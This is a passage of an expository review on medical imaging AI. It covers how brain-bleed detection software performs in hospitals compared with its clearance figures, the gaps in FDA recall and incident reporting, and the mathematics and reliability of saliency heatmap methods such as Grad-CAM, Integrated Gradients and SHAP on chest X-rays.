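Software that looks for bleeding on head CT scans is among the most studied AI in radiology, and it does well in published studies. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, a meta-analysis that searched the literature up to December 2025, pooled 51 studies and found a sensitivity of 94.5% and a specificity of 95.3%. But *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis of 45 studies, found that sensitivity was 7.0% to 8.1% lower in real-world use than on benchmarks.

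*Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model for Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of the recent hospital evaluations. It is a conference abstract, and the researchers followed it with a full article in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026. According to the abstract, a commercial product processed 52,719 head scans over a year. The researchers excluded uncertain cases and bleeds after surgery, which left 48,208 scans, 3,136 of them with a bleed. The product had a sensitivity of 81.5% and a specificity of 97.4% on these scans, compared with 93.6% and 92.3% in the figures on which the FDA had cleared it for sale.

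That amounts to about 580 missed bleeds, when the clearance figures would have led a hospital to expect 200. But there were also about 1,170 false flags instead of the expected 3,470. A higher threshold produces fewer false flags and more misses, so the software may not have become as much worse at telling bleeds from healthy brains as the sensitivity suggests.

Some of the labels may also be wrong. There were too many scans to reread, so the researchers had the language model GPT-4o extract the diagnoses from radiologists' reports. Its specificity was 97% in a check on 100 examinations, which is too few to rule out an error rate of 1%. If it wrongly labelled even 1% of the bleed-free scans as bleeds, about 450 of the 3,136 labelled bleeds would be false, and the product's sensitivity on the real ones would be about 95%. The drop from 93.6% to 81.5% is therefore less certain than the size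 of the study suggests.

The pattern of misses is more convincing because other researchers found a similar one using labels written by people. Chavoshi and colleagues report a sensitivity of 95.9% for bleeds larger than 10 mm and 75.2% for small ones, and of 86.8% for fresh bleeds and 66.8% for old ones. In Geneva, Pedrini and colleagues used an attending radiologist's final report to determine what counted as a bleed. They found a sensitivity of 95.2% for patients bleeding in several places and 69.2% for those bleeding in one. The software detected only two of eight old bleeds under the skull's lining, while radiology residents reading the same scans without seeing its output detected all eight.

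In Stockholm, researchers ran three products on the same scans, all of them cleared for sale in the United States and Europe:

| Evaluation | Product | Scans | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chavoshi and colleagues | Not named | 48,208 | 81.5% | 97.4% | about 69% |
| Pedrini and colleagues | Aidoc | 2,153 | 84.0% | 94.4% | 73% |
| Stockholm comparison | Aidoc | 3,902 | 90.3% | 99.0% | 80% |
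| Stockholm comparison | Product A | 3,902 | 61.4% | 97.2% | 51% |
| Stockholm comparison | Product B | 3,902 | 63.6% | 97.5% | 54% |

Even these sensitivities may be slightly too high. The Stockholm researchers counted a scan as healthy if two radiologists and all three products classified it as healthy, so a bleed that all of them missed would not count as a miss.

Products A and B have nearly the same scores but fail differently. Product A put 85 of its 110 false marks on normal structures, either a fold of membrane between the halves of the brain or the large veins nearby. Product B put only 7 of its 98 false marks there. It put 23 in ordinary brain tissue and another 17 in places where the reviewers could find nothing to explain the mark. A radiologist could quickly learn to discount product A's most common mistake, but couldn't learn to do the same for marks with no visible cause.

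Aidoc's results also vary between hospitals. Pedrini and colleagues list five other evaluations of the same software, with sensitivities from 68.2% to 92.3%. The patients and study methods differed, so nobody can say how much of that range comes from the software, but a hospital choosing a product still has to consider the full range. False alarms also annoy the people who use these tools daily. In *Trust Calibration, False-Alarm Burden, and Self-Reported Vigilance Behaviors Among Radiologists*, Del Gaizo (2026) surveyed radiologists in a national network that reads scans remotely. They complained of many false positives, often from image artefacts.

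### What recalls and incident reports capture

Failures of this size mostly don't show up in safety databases. Babic and colleagues searched the FDA's database of incident reports for AI devices of all kinds and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, linked to a list of 823 devices. More than 98% of the reports concerned fewer than five devices. The two that stood out were a machine that identifies microbes and a blood-sugar monitor, neither of which reads medical images. None of the reports recorded where the event happened. Two were filed as deaths, but neither report attributed the death to the device.

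The reporting system is designed for single events in which a device malfunctioned. A missed brain bleed rarely fits that description. If the radiologist sees the bleed anyway, there is no injury to report, and if the radiologist also misses it, the error may go unnoticed. One miss also doesn't prove a malfunction, since a product with 93.6% sensitivity should miss about one bleed in sixteen. Babic and colleagues make the same point about calibration. If a device gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of disease and only 30 are ill, the device is poorly calibrated, but no single patient's result shows it.

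Recalls capture somewhat more. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 AI devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls, and 43% of all the recalls came within a year of clearance. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 43 recalled devices among 903, including 30 of the 692 in radiology. They also searched the FDA's incident reports and the safety notices of 18 European countries, and found no entry in either source for 22 of the 43 devices, even though each had a problem serious enough for a recall.

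*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reports that 5.8% of cleared AI devices had a recall and 5.2% had a reported adverse event, lower rates than for comparable devices without AI. This is weak evidence that AI devices are safer, because so little gets reported.

It is also uncertain whether testing before sale prevents recalls. Nearly all AI devices reach the US market by a route that doesn't require a trial on new patients. In Lee and colleagues' analysis, devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. In Ren and colleagues' data, manufacturers recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. But devices also differ in other ways that affect recalls. For instance, hardware sold with software had a far higher recall rate than software alone.

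### Which failures better testing can foresee

Testing can predict a failure if somebody can name the conditions for it in advance and collect enough cases. For example, any hospital could label small and old brain bleeds in a test set and count how many the software catches. But this can require many scans. If 5% of patients have a disease and 5% of those have its rare form, it takes about 20,000 patients to find 50 rare cases. The method is also limited to subgroups that somebody thought of, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that new treatments and new diseases can make any list of them obsolete. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that failures also don't always follow the records developers already have, such as age or sex.

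Developers can look for subgroups that nobody has named by checking the errors for a pattern, which is how the radiologist found the chest drains. The reviewer has to recognise the pattern, though, and a very rare subgroup may produce too few errors to form one. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also used software to group the images of collapsed lungs by the network's internal numbers. Drains appeared in 17% of images in the group with many errors and 84% in the group with few, so a person comparing the groups would have had a good clue that drains mattered. The same method barely separated the subgroups in the bone X-rays.

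Developers can check for underspecification by training several copies of a classifier and comparing them on altered images and images from unfamiliar cameras. If the copies disagree, that suggests the training data left something undecided. Agreement is less informative, because the copies may still disagree on images from a camera that wasn't in the comparison.

A test done before a classifier is installed can't include scanners or patients that arrive later. When the software company issues a new version, a hospital can compare it with the old one on the same stored scans. A new scanner is harder to prepare for, because the hospital has no scans from it with known diagnoses until it has been in use for a while. The remaining option is to keep comparing the software's output with the final diagnoses, but Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial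 Hemorrhage Detection AI*, note that hospitals commonly don't monitor these tools after installation. Language models that read radiologists' reports have made such monitoring much cheaper, but it can detect a drop of a few percentage points in sensitivity only if the error in the labels is smaller than the drop.

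## How is a heatmap computed, and what does it measure?

The attribution of part of an image can measure how much the score would change if that part became slightly brighter, or how much the score would drop if it were missing. These quantities can differ widely, so two heatmaps of the same decision can look different even when the software has calculated both correctly.

### Plain gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used one of the simplest calculations. The software runs the image through the network, then works backwards from the score to find how steeply the score would rise or fall if each pixel became slightly brighter. Training uses the same calculus to adjust the weights, but here the weights stay fixed. With *S* for the score and *x*ᵢ for the brightness of pixel *i*, the heatmap is

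*M*ᵢ = |∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ|.

For very small changes, a network behaves almost like a weighted sum of the pixels, with these slopes as the weights. The map therefore shows which pixels move the score most when each is changed by the same small amount. The formula takes the absolute value of each slope, so a pixel that lowers the score when it brightens looks the same as one that raises it.

The plain gradient can miss pixels that produced the score, because it measures only how the score responds to small changes in each pixel. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example with a single pixel of brightness *x* and the score 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*). The score rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the slope is 0, so the pixel gets no attribution, although the score would be 0 if the pixel were black. Similarly, if a network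 already gives a large collapsed lung the highest possible score, small changes along the lung's edge may barely change the score, and the plain gradient would then leave the edge blank.

### Occlusion

Another approach is to cover part of the image and run the classifier again, as Zeiler and Fergus did in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). The software slides a grey or black square across the image and records the drop in the score at each position:

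attribution of a patch = *S*(image) − *S*(image with the patch covered).

Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time to measure how much the score depends on it. It works without access to the inside of the network, but it is slow. Covering a 224-by-224-pixel image with 16-pixel squares laid side by side takes 196 extra runs, and overlapping squares take many more. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) timed 13 attribution methods. Occlusion took 11 seconds per image, while the plain gradient took about 0.03 seconds.

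The covered patch can also change the network's output simply because it looks unlike anything in the training images. On a chest X-ray, where air is black, a black square could even look like the disease.

### Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, a heatmap method, relies on the structure of convolutional networks, the standard type in medical imaging for most of the past decade. Their layers slide small filters over the image. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map, with high values where the filter's pattern appears. Many of these networks end by averaging each feature map in the last layer. They multiply each average by a weight, add up the results, and add a constant called the bias.

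Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, applied the same weights to the grids before averaging. The result is the class activation map. With *A*ₖ(*u*, *v*) for the value of feature map *k* at position (*u*, *v*) and *w*ₖ for its weight, it is

*M*(*u*, *v*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ *A*ₖ(*u*, *v*).

Suppose a tiny network has two feature maps of 2 by 2 positions, with weights 1 and −0.5, and a bias of 0.2.

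| Position | Feature map 1 | Feature map 2 | Class activation map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Average | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The network's score is 1 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.95. Adding the bias to the average of the class activation map gives the same score, 0.75 + 0.2 = 0.95. A final step converts this raw score to a value between 0 and 1, in this case 0.72. The 4 is evidence for the finding and the −1 is evidence against it.

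A class activation map requires a network that ends in averages and a weighted sum. Other networks need rebuilding and retraining first, which raised the classification error of one standard network by about three percentage points in a comparison by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*. They avoided this by using slopes in place of the weights. Grad-CAM takes the slope of the score with respect to every value in feature map *k* and averages these slopes to get a weight αₖ. It then combines the maps and sets negative values to zero:

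*L*(*u*, *v*) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ *A*ₖ(*u*, *v*)).

In the example, each position supplies a quarter of its feature map's average, so the weights are 0.25 and −0.125. The combined map has 1 at top left and −0.25 at bottom right. These values are a quarter of those in the class activation map, but the difference disappears when the software scales the colours to the highest value. Grad-CAM then sets the negative value to zero, so only the top left corner is highlighted.

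Selvaraju and colleagues removed negative values because they wanted to locate objects in everyday photographs. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, evidence against "cat" probably lies on the dog, and leaving it in made the maps worse at locating the cat. In medicine, evidence against a finding can matter more. If the 2 in the second feature map were 16, the Grad-CAM picture would stay the same, but the score would fall from 0.95 to −0.8, or 0.31 after squeezing, and a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would no longer flag the finding.

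Grad-CAM maps are also coarse. DenseNet-121, a convolutional network widely used for chest X-rays, reduces a 320-by-320-pixel image to feature maps of 10 by 10 positions (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*). If the X-ray covers 40 cm of the patient, each position represents a square 4 cm wide. The smooth blob on the screen comes from enlarging this grid, so its outline is a poor guide to the outline of whatever the network detected.

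### Why the map is not a second opinion

The match between map and score in the example is no accident. Take any network that ends in average pooling and a linear layer, the technical names for the averages and the weighted sum. If the feature maps have *H* × *W* positions and the bias is *b*, the score is

*S* = *b* + Σₖ *w*ₖ × (1/*HW*) Σᵤᵥ *A*ₖ(*u*, *v*).

The order of addition doesn't matter, so the sum over feature maps can come first:

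*S* = *b* + (1/*HW*) Σᵤᵥ Σₖ *w*ₖ *A*ₖ(*u*, *v*) = *b* + (1/*HW*) Σᵤᵥ *M*(*u*, *v*).

Rearranging gives

Σᵤᵥ *M*(*u*, *v*) = *HW* × (*S* − *b*).

The values in the full map always add up to the number of positions times the difference between the score and the bias. In the example, 4 − 1 = 4 × (0.95 − 0.2) = 3. Zhou and colleagues published the first version of this identity, for networks that have no bias and add up the feature maps instead of averaging them. Chapagai and colleagues gave the version above and confirmed on eight X-rays that Grad-CAM, before negative values are removed, matches the class activation map apart from the factor *HW* and tiny rounding errors.

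The heatmap shows how much each part of the image contributes to the score. Both come from the same feature maps and weights, so a mistake that raises the score also brightens the heatmap. A doctor who sees a high score and a bright heatmap may therefore wrongly take the heatmap as confirmation of the score.

The map does add the location of the evidence. Two X-rays can both score 0.95, one because of something in the lung and the other because of a metal marker in the corner, and their maps would differ. The identity doesn't show whether location helps to separate right flags from wrong ones, so that has to be tested by experiment.

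### Why transformers are harder to map

Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, a calculation called attention mixes information between the tokens. The standard design adds a class token, which belongs to no patch, and the network computes its score from that token alone.

The score is then no longer an average over positions, so no equivalent identity holds. Applying Grad-CAM to the last layer would give a blank map, because changing a patch's token there doesn't affect the score, so all the slopes are zero. Nishankar and colleagues and Chapagai and colleagues both applied it at the start of the last block of layers instead, before the final exchange with the class token. But earlier layers have already mixed information between patches, so a hot spot at one position may reflect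 something elsewhere in the image.

Nishankar and colleagues ran their 13 methods, where applicable, on one convolutional network and seven transformers, using 1,000 everyday photographs. They checked how often the hottest point of each map fell inside a box around the object, which a random point would do about 61% of the time. Plain gradients did so in 82% of photographs on the convolutional network and 65% on the standard transformer. Grad-CAM did so in 98% on the convolutional network and 93% on the standard transformer, but only 55% on a transformer with a faster form of attention. Each network produced a different ranking of the methods, and the average correlation between these rankings was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Good results on convolutional networks are therefore weak evidence that a method suits a particular transformer.

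Some methods use the model's attention weights. Attention rollout multiplies these weights from layer to layer to trace how much each patch could have contributed to the class token. The calculation doesn't involve the score for any particular finding, so an X-ray flagged for a fracture and a collapsed lung would get the same map for both. Cheng et al. (2025) found that rollout couldn't distinguish between different objects in everyday images. Six of the seven transformers that Nishankar and colleagues tested have no class token, so rollout can't be used on them.

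### Integrated Gradients and the black baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to fix the flat-score problem of the plain gradient. The user chooses a baseline, an image meant to contain no information, which is usually all black. The software makes a series of blends that fade from the baseline to the real image, typically 20 to 300 of them, and calculates the slope for every pixel in each blend. It averages the slopes and multiplies each pixel's average by how much that pixel differs from the baseline. With *x* for the image and *x′* for the baseline, the formula is

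IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x′*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*S*(*x′* + α(*x* − *x′*))/∂*x*ᵢ dα.

In the one-pixel example, where *x* = 2 and the baseline is 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the fade and 0 for the second half. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole rise in the score. In general, Integrated Gradients divides the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score among the pixels, so their attributions add up to *S*(*x*) − *S*(*x′*). This property is called completeness.

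With a black baseline, the first factor in the formula, *x*ᵢ − *x′*ᵢ, is 0 for a black pixel, so the attribution is 0 whatever the network does with that pixel. For a dark grey pixel, the factor is small and shrinks the attribution. This is a problem on X-rays when the sign of disease is dark, like the strip of air in a collapsed lung.

Suppose a network scores that strip as 1 − *x*, where *x* is the strip's brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If a patient's strip is completely black, the score is 1. The black baseline also scores 1, so there is no difference in score to attribute, and the strip gets no credit. If we change only the baseline to white, which scores 0, the same strip gets (0 − 1) × (−1) = 1, all of the credit.

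A white baseline can instead hide the influence of white areas, such as bone and metal markers on an X-ray. Metal markers helped networks recognise a hospital in the study by Zech and colleagues, so an auditor who used a white baseline could miss that shortcut. Averaging over many baselines, as Chapagai and colleagues did with 50 ordinary X-rays, avoids dependence on a single shade but makes each attribution a comparison with those 50 patients.

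Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline image that the network scores near zero and that conveys "a complete absence of signal". A black image fits that description for photographs of objects. They also used a black baseline for a network that grades diabetic eye disease, and found positive attributions around the edges of lesions and negative ones inside. They concluded that the network focuses on the boundary of a lesion. A different baseline might have produced different attributions.

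They also listed desirable properties and argued that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its kind that satisfies them all. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that others later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and they give four sets of properties that do uniquely identify the method. But even a proof of uniqueness doesn't determine which baseline a radiologist should use.

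### LIME and SHAP

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) replaces the network with a simple formula that imitates it near one image. The software divides the image into irregular pieces of similar-looking pixels, covers random combinations of them, and records the score each time. Chapagai and colleagues used 1,000 combinations per explanation. LIME then fits the weighted sum

*S* ≈ β₀ + β₁*z*₁ + β₂*z*₂ + … ,

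where *z*ⱼ is 1 if piece *j* is visible and 0 if it is covered. The weight βⱼ is the attribution of that piece. It estimates how much the piece adds to the score on average, over many versions of the image in which other pieces are missing. Those versions can look very unlike an X-ray, as with occlusion, and the weighted sum may imitate the network poorly.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) takes its rule from economics, where it serves to share the cost of a project among the participants. The software starts from a baseline and adds the pieces of the image one at a time, noting how much the score changes with each. The change depends on which pieces are already there, so SHAP averages over all possible orders:

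φⱼ = average over all orders of [*S*(earlier pieces and *j*) − *S*(earlier pieces)].

These attributions are also complete, because the changes add up to the total difference from the baseline whatever the order. Sundararajan and colleagues note that an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000! possible orders, far more than any computer could try. SHAP software for images therefore approximates the attributions. One method covers groups of pixels. Chapagai and colleagues used another, which is essentially Integrated Gradients averaged over many baselines.

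Integrated Gradients and SHAP can still disagree in principle. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a score equal to the smaller of two inputs, where the inputs are 1 and 3 and the baseline is 0 for both. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, since that input alone limits the score. SHAP's rule gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer over the other.

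### Different networks with the same attributions

A more serious problem is that networks with different behaviour can have identical attributions. Suppose an X-ray shows the edge of a collapsed lung and a chest drain. Let *u* be 1 if the edge is visible and 0 if not, and let *v* be the same for the drain. One network needs both signs and computes *u* × *v*. Another needs only one of them and computes *u* + *v* − *u* × *v*. Both give this X-ray a score of 1. The attributions of edge and drain, with a baseline that shows neither, are:

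| Method | Network that needs both signs | Network that needs either sign |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Occlusion | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| LIME, all combinations weighted equally | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| SHAP | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Only the second network can recognise a collapsed lung before anyone has put in a drain, which a developer would want to know. The bottom three methods produce the same result for both networks. Occlusion produces different results, but a reader could take its zeros for the second network to mean that neither sign matters, even though covering both would lower the score from 1 to 0.

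Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this kind of failure is general. Their theorem concerns someone who sees only the attributions and wants to know how the score responds when one feature, such as a pixel, changes within some range around its present value. It has four conditions:

- The attribution method is complete.
- The method is also linear. If the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.
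- The feature can vary continuously, and the baseline gives it at least some chance of a value outside the range in question.
- The network could be any member of a rich family, which includes every combination of the behaviours in question near the image with simple, piecewise straight-line behaviour further away. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

Take any two possible behaviours near the image, such as a score that rises with the pixel's brightness and one that falls. Under these conditions, any rule for telling them apart from the attributions has

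sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1,

where both numbers are for the networks on which the rule does worst. Tossing a coin gives exactly 1. Integrated Gradients and SHAP both satisfy the first two conditions.

For any behaviour near the image and any attribution value, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a network that has both by adjusting its scores further away. A positive attribution therefore doesn't guarantee that increasing the feature raises the score, and a zero attribution doesn't guarantee that the score doesn't depend on the feature. For example, suppose an image is a single pixel with brightness 0.5 and the baseline is black. Two networks both score 0 for black and 0.8 for the image, but the first network's score is still rising at 0.5, while the second's peaked at 0.4 and is now falling. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference between the image and baseline scores,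 which is 0.8 for both networks, so the attribution can't show whether a brighter pixel would raise the score.

This is a worst-case result, and the methods might do better on networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues tested that on eight datasets, training ten networks on each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all the tests. Integrated Gradients' results also depended on the baseline, and there was no way to know beforehand which baseline would do better. On the three image datasets, plain gradients and LIME were close to guessing too. But those datasets contained small pictures of digits, clothes and everyday objects, and the tests concerned single pixels, which rarely affect a score much. The theorem extends to groups of pixels, but the experiments don't show how badly the methods do on regions of an X-ray.

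The theorem does not cover Grad-CAM, because Grad-CAM uses no baseline and its map is not complete once the negative values are removed. Grad-CAM does not necessarily do better, though. The earlier example, in which scores of 0.95 and −0.8 gave the same picture, shows that it also loses information about the network.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions if these contain one group of correlated features. Neighbouring pixels are usually correlated. The paper proposes giving the whole group one attribution, so in the example above, edge and drain would share a single number.

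### Asking a narrower question

The theorem leaves room for methods that answer one precisely stated question. The plain gradient reliably shows whether the score responds to a feature, provided the change is small enough. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest making the change and running the network again. Suppose the score can't change faster than some constant *L* times the change in the image, the same kind of limit that Babic and colleagues use to define stability. A developer wants to know whether the score moves by at least ε when one pixel changes by up to δ. Trying *n* random values of the pixel never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with a probability of at least

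1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ.

With *L* = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs are enough to detect an effect of this size 92% of the time. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that for a ten-pixel watermark, about 20,000 runs would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time.

Checking every way in which the ten pixels could change takes that much computation. To find out only whether a hospital's marker affects the score, a developer can replace it with plain background and run each X-ray through the classifier once more. The comparison of mole photographs with and without surgical ink was a test of this kind. Such a test measures a marker's effect directly, but somebody has to suspect the marker first.

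## Do heatmaps reflect the model and point at the disease?

Testing a heatmap is hard because nobody has the correct one to compare it with. Radiologists who outline a collapsed lung can't tell what a network used to detect it. Researchers have therefore tested for properties that a good heatmap should have. The most basic is that the map should depend on what the network has learned.

### Scrambling the weights

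*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, one layer after another, starting with the layer nearest the score. Once every layer is random, the network has lost everything it learned, so a map that explains the trained network should change. Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps did change. Guided Backprop, a variant of the plain gradient that discards negative slopes while working back through the network, produced almost the same picture throughout. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backprop by Grad-CAM.

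The Guided Backprop pictures closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in an image without using a neural network. On an X-ray, such a picture would outline the ribs, the heart and the border of the lung. A radiologist might find it convincing regardless of what the classifier had learned.

Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. In one example, a photographed bird was still visible in the map after much of the network had been scrambled, but the pattern of positive and negative attributions was completely different. The bird stayed visible because the method multiplies the slopes by each pixel's difference from the baseline, which lets the image show through even if the slopes are meaningless. Viewers could easily miss the change in pattern if the map showed only the size of each attribution and not its sign.

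In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels. The networks memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed again. Guided Backprop maps changed somewhat, but still highlighted parts of the image that would look plausible to a viewer.

### Eight methods on chest X-rays

*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) applied the scrambling test and three other tests to two public collections of chest X-rays, one for collapsed lung and one for pneumonia. Besides the methods already described, it tested SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image, and XRAI, which adds up Integrated Gradients over whole regions.

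In the table, the first answer in each cell is for collapsed lung and the second for pneumonia.

| Method | Locates the disease better than an average outline | Changes enough when weights are scrambled | Similar after retraining | Similar across two network designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | no / no | no / yes | no / no | no / no |
| SmoothGrad | no / no | no / yes | no / no | no / no |
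| Integrated Gradients | no / no | no / no | no / no | no / no |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | no / no | no / yes | no / no | no / no |
| Grad-CAM | no / no | yes / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| Guided Backprop | no / no | yes / yes | no / yes | no / no |
| Guided Grad-CAM | no / no | yes / yes | yes / yes | no / yes |
| XRAI | yes / yes | no / no | yes / yes | no / yes |

Every method failed at least one test. The most damaging results are in the first column, which compares each method with an "average outline". This is a single picture made by averaging the experts' outlines from other patients, so it shows where the disease usually is and doesn't depend on the X-ray being explained. Only XRAI did better than this picture. On collapsed lung, Grad-CAM and the two guided methods did not differ significantly from it, and the other four did worse.

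Scores for locating disease run from 0 to 1 and measure how well a method classifies each pixel as diseased or not. For collapsed lung, XRAI scored 0.224, the average outline scored 0.142, and a U-Net, a network that learns from experts' outlines to draw its own, scored 0.404. For pneumonia, SmoothGrad maps from a scrambled network matched the experts' boxes better than maps from the trained one.

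XRAI was the best at locating disease, but it failed the scrambling test on both collections because its maps changed too little when scrambling erased the network's training. A hospital that chose its heatmap method by how well the maps matched the disease would have picked XRAI despite this failure.

### Does the scrambling test depend on the task?

Guided Backprop failed the scrambling test in Adebayo's experiments and passed it in Arun's, although both groups scrambled the same network design, Inception v3. Part of the reason may be that Arun and colleagues passed a method if scrambling changed its map at least as much as switching to another patient's X-ray did.

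The result may also depend on the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that many test images in the original experiments show a single object in the centre. Even an untrained network responds more to that object than to the empty background, and a correct map of the trained network should highlight the same object. The maps of the trained and untrained networks can therefore look alike even when the heatmap method is not at fault.

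To test this, they made images in which only part of the content mattered. In one task, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name the object from the first group (the espresso) and ignore the other. Guided Backprop highlighted both objects for a scrambled network but only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed the test.

A chest X-ray is arguably more like these joined photographs than like a picture of one bird, because the disease is a small part of a crowded image. That might explain why Guided Backprop passed the test on X-rays, though nobody has tested this explanation directly. The objection weakens the case against methods that fail the test without strengthening the case for methods that pass. Yona and Greenfeld also think the test may be too easy to separate good methods from bad ones.

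### Retrained networks and rival methods

Arun and colleagues measured repeatability by training the same network design twice and comparing the two networks' heatmaps of each X-ray on a scale where 1 means identical. For collapsed lung, XRAI scored 0.64 and SmoothGrad 0.18, while two separately trained U-Nets scored 0.98. The table's pass mark of 0.5 is just the middle of the scale.

Two networks with equal test scores can rely on different evidence, as D'Amour and colleagues' retrained copies suggest, and faithful heatmaps of those networks should differ. Low repeatability may therefore reflect a difference between the networks rather than a fault in the heatmap. An edge detector would get a perfect repeatability score because its output never depends on the network. XRAI's high repeatability is therefore less impressive, given that it failed the scrambling test.

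Low repeatability matters to a hospital that receives a retrained version of its software. *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics* reports five training runs that differed only in their random starting weights, all on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays from Stanford. The overlap between the heatmaps and the regions experts had marked varied substantially between runs, and so did accuracy. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, found much steadier results over three runs per model, but they averaged across 200 images in each run, which can hide changes in individual heatmaps.

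Different heatmap methods also give different maps for the same network. In *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* (2023), Sigut, Fumero and colleagues trained 20 networks of four designs to detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, in photographs of the eye, and applied nine heatmap methods to each. The maps were somewhat similar across networks of the same design but differed between methods. The regions they marked as important generally didn't match the ones doctors use for diagnosis.

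The method that differs most from the others can change with the network. Chapagai and colleagues compared how strongly three methods concentrated their attributions on the chest. LIME differed most from the others on a convolutional network, and Grad-CAM did on a transformer. These methods measure different quantities, so disagreement doesn't prove that any of them is wrong, but it does mean that the map a doctor sees depends on the choice of method.

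### Deleting the highlighted pixels

A deletion test covers the part of the image that the heatmap marks as hottest, then the next hottest, and records the model's confidence after each step. If the heatmap is faithful, confidence should fall quickly. The usual score is the area under the confidence curve, so lower is better. An insertion test works in reverse, starting from an empty image and restoring the hottest parts first.

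The result depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested seven heatmap methods on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one. They covered patches with black, with white or with the darkest value in the scan. They also used attention masking, which makes the transformer leave the chosen patches out of its calculation altogether. These are some of the deletion scores:

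| Order of deletion | Black patches | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |

When deletion meant covering parts of the image with black patches, using a heatmap to choose what to delete was barely better than choosing at random, probably because the black value lay outside the range of any real scan and the patches disrupted the model wherever they were. With attention masking, all three heatmap methods clearly beat random deletion. A researcher who used only black patches might have concluded that these heatmaps were worthless.

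Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the ranking of methods also changed, but the same two methods took the top two places under every kind of deletion, and the differences between them were well within the margin of error. A heatmap can be faithful to a poor model, so the model's low accuracy (57% on 116 test scans) matters less than it might seem.

They also found that Grad-CAM did better partly because it makes a separate map for each diagnosis, which attention rollout can't do. When they averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three diagnoses, its score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, which was worse than attention rollout's 0.413.

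Convolutional networks have no attention mechanism to mask. One alternative is to fill the deleted pixels with values blended from their neighbours, which looks more natural. Another is to retrain the network on the altered images so that they resemble its training data, but this tests a different network from the one the hospital uses.

### Overlap with an expert's outline

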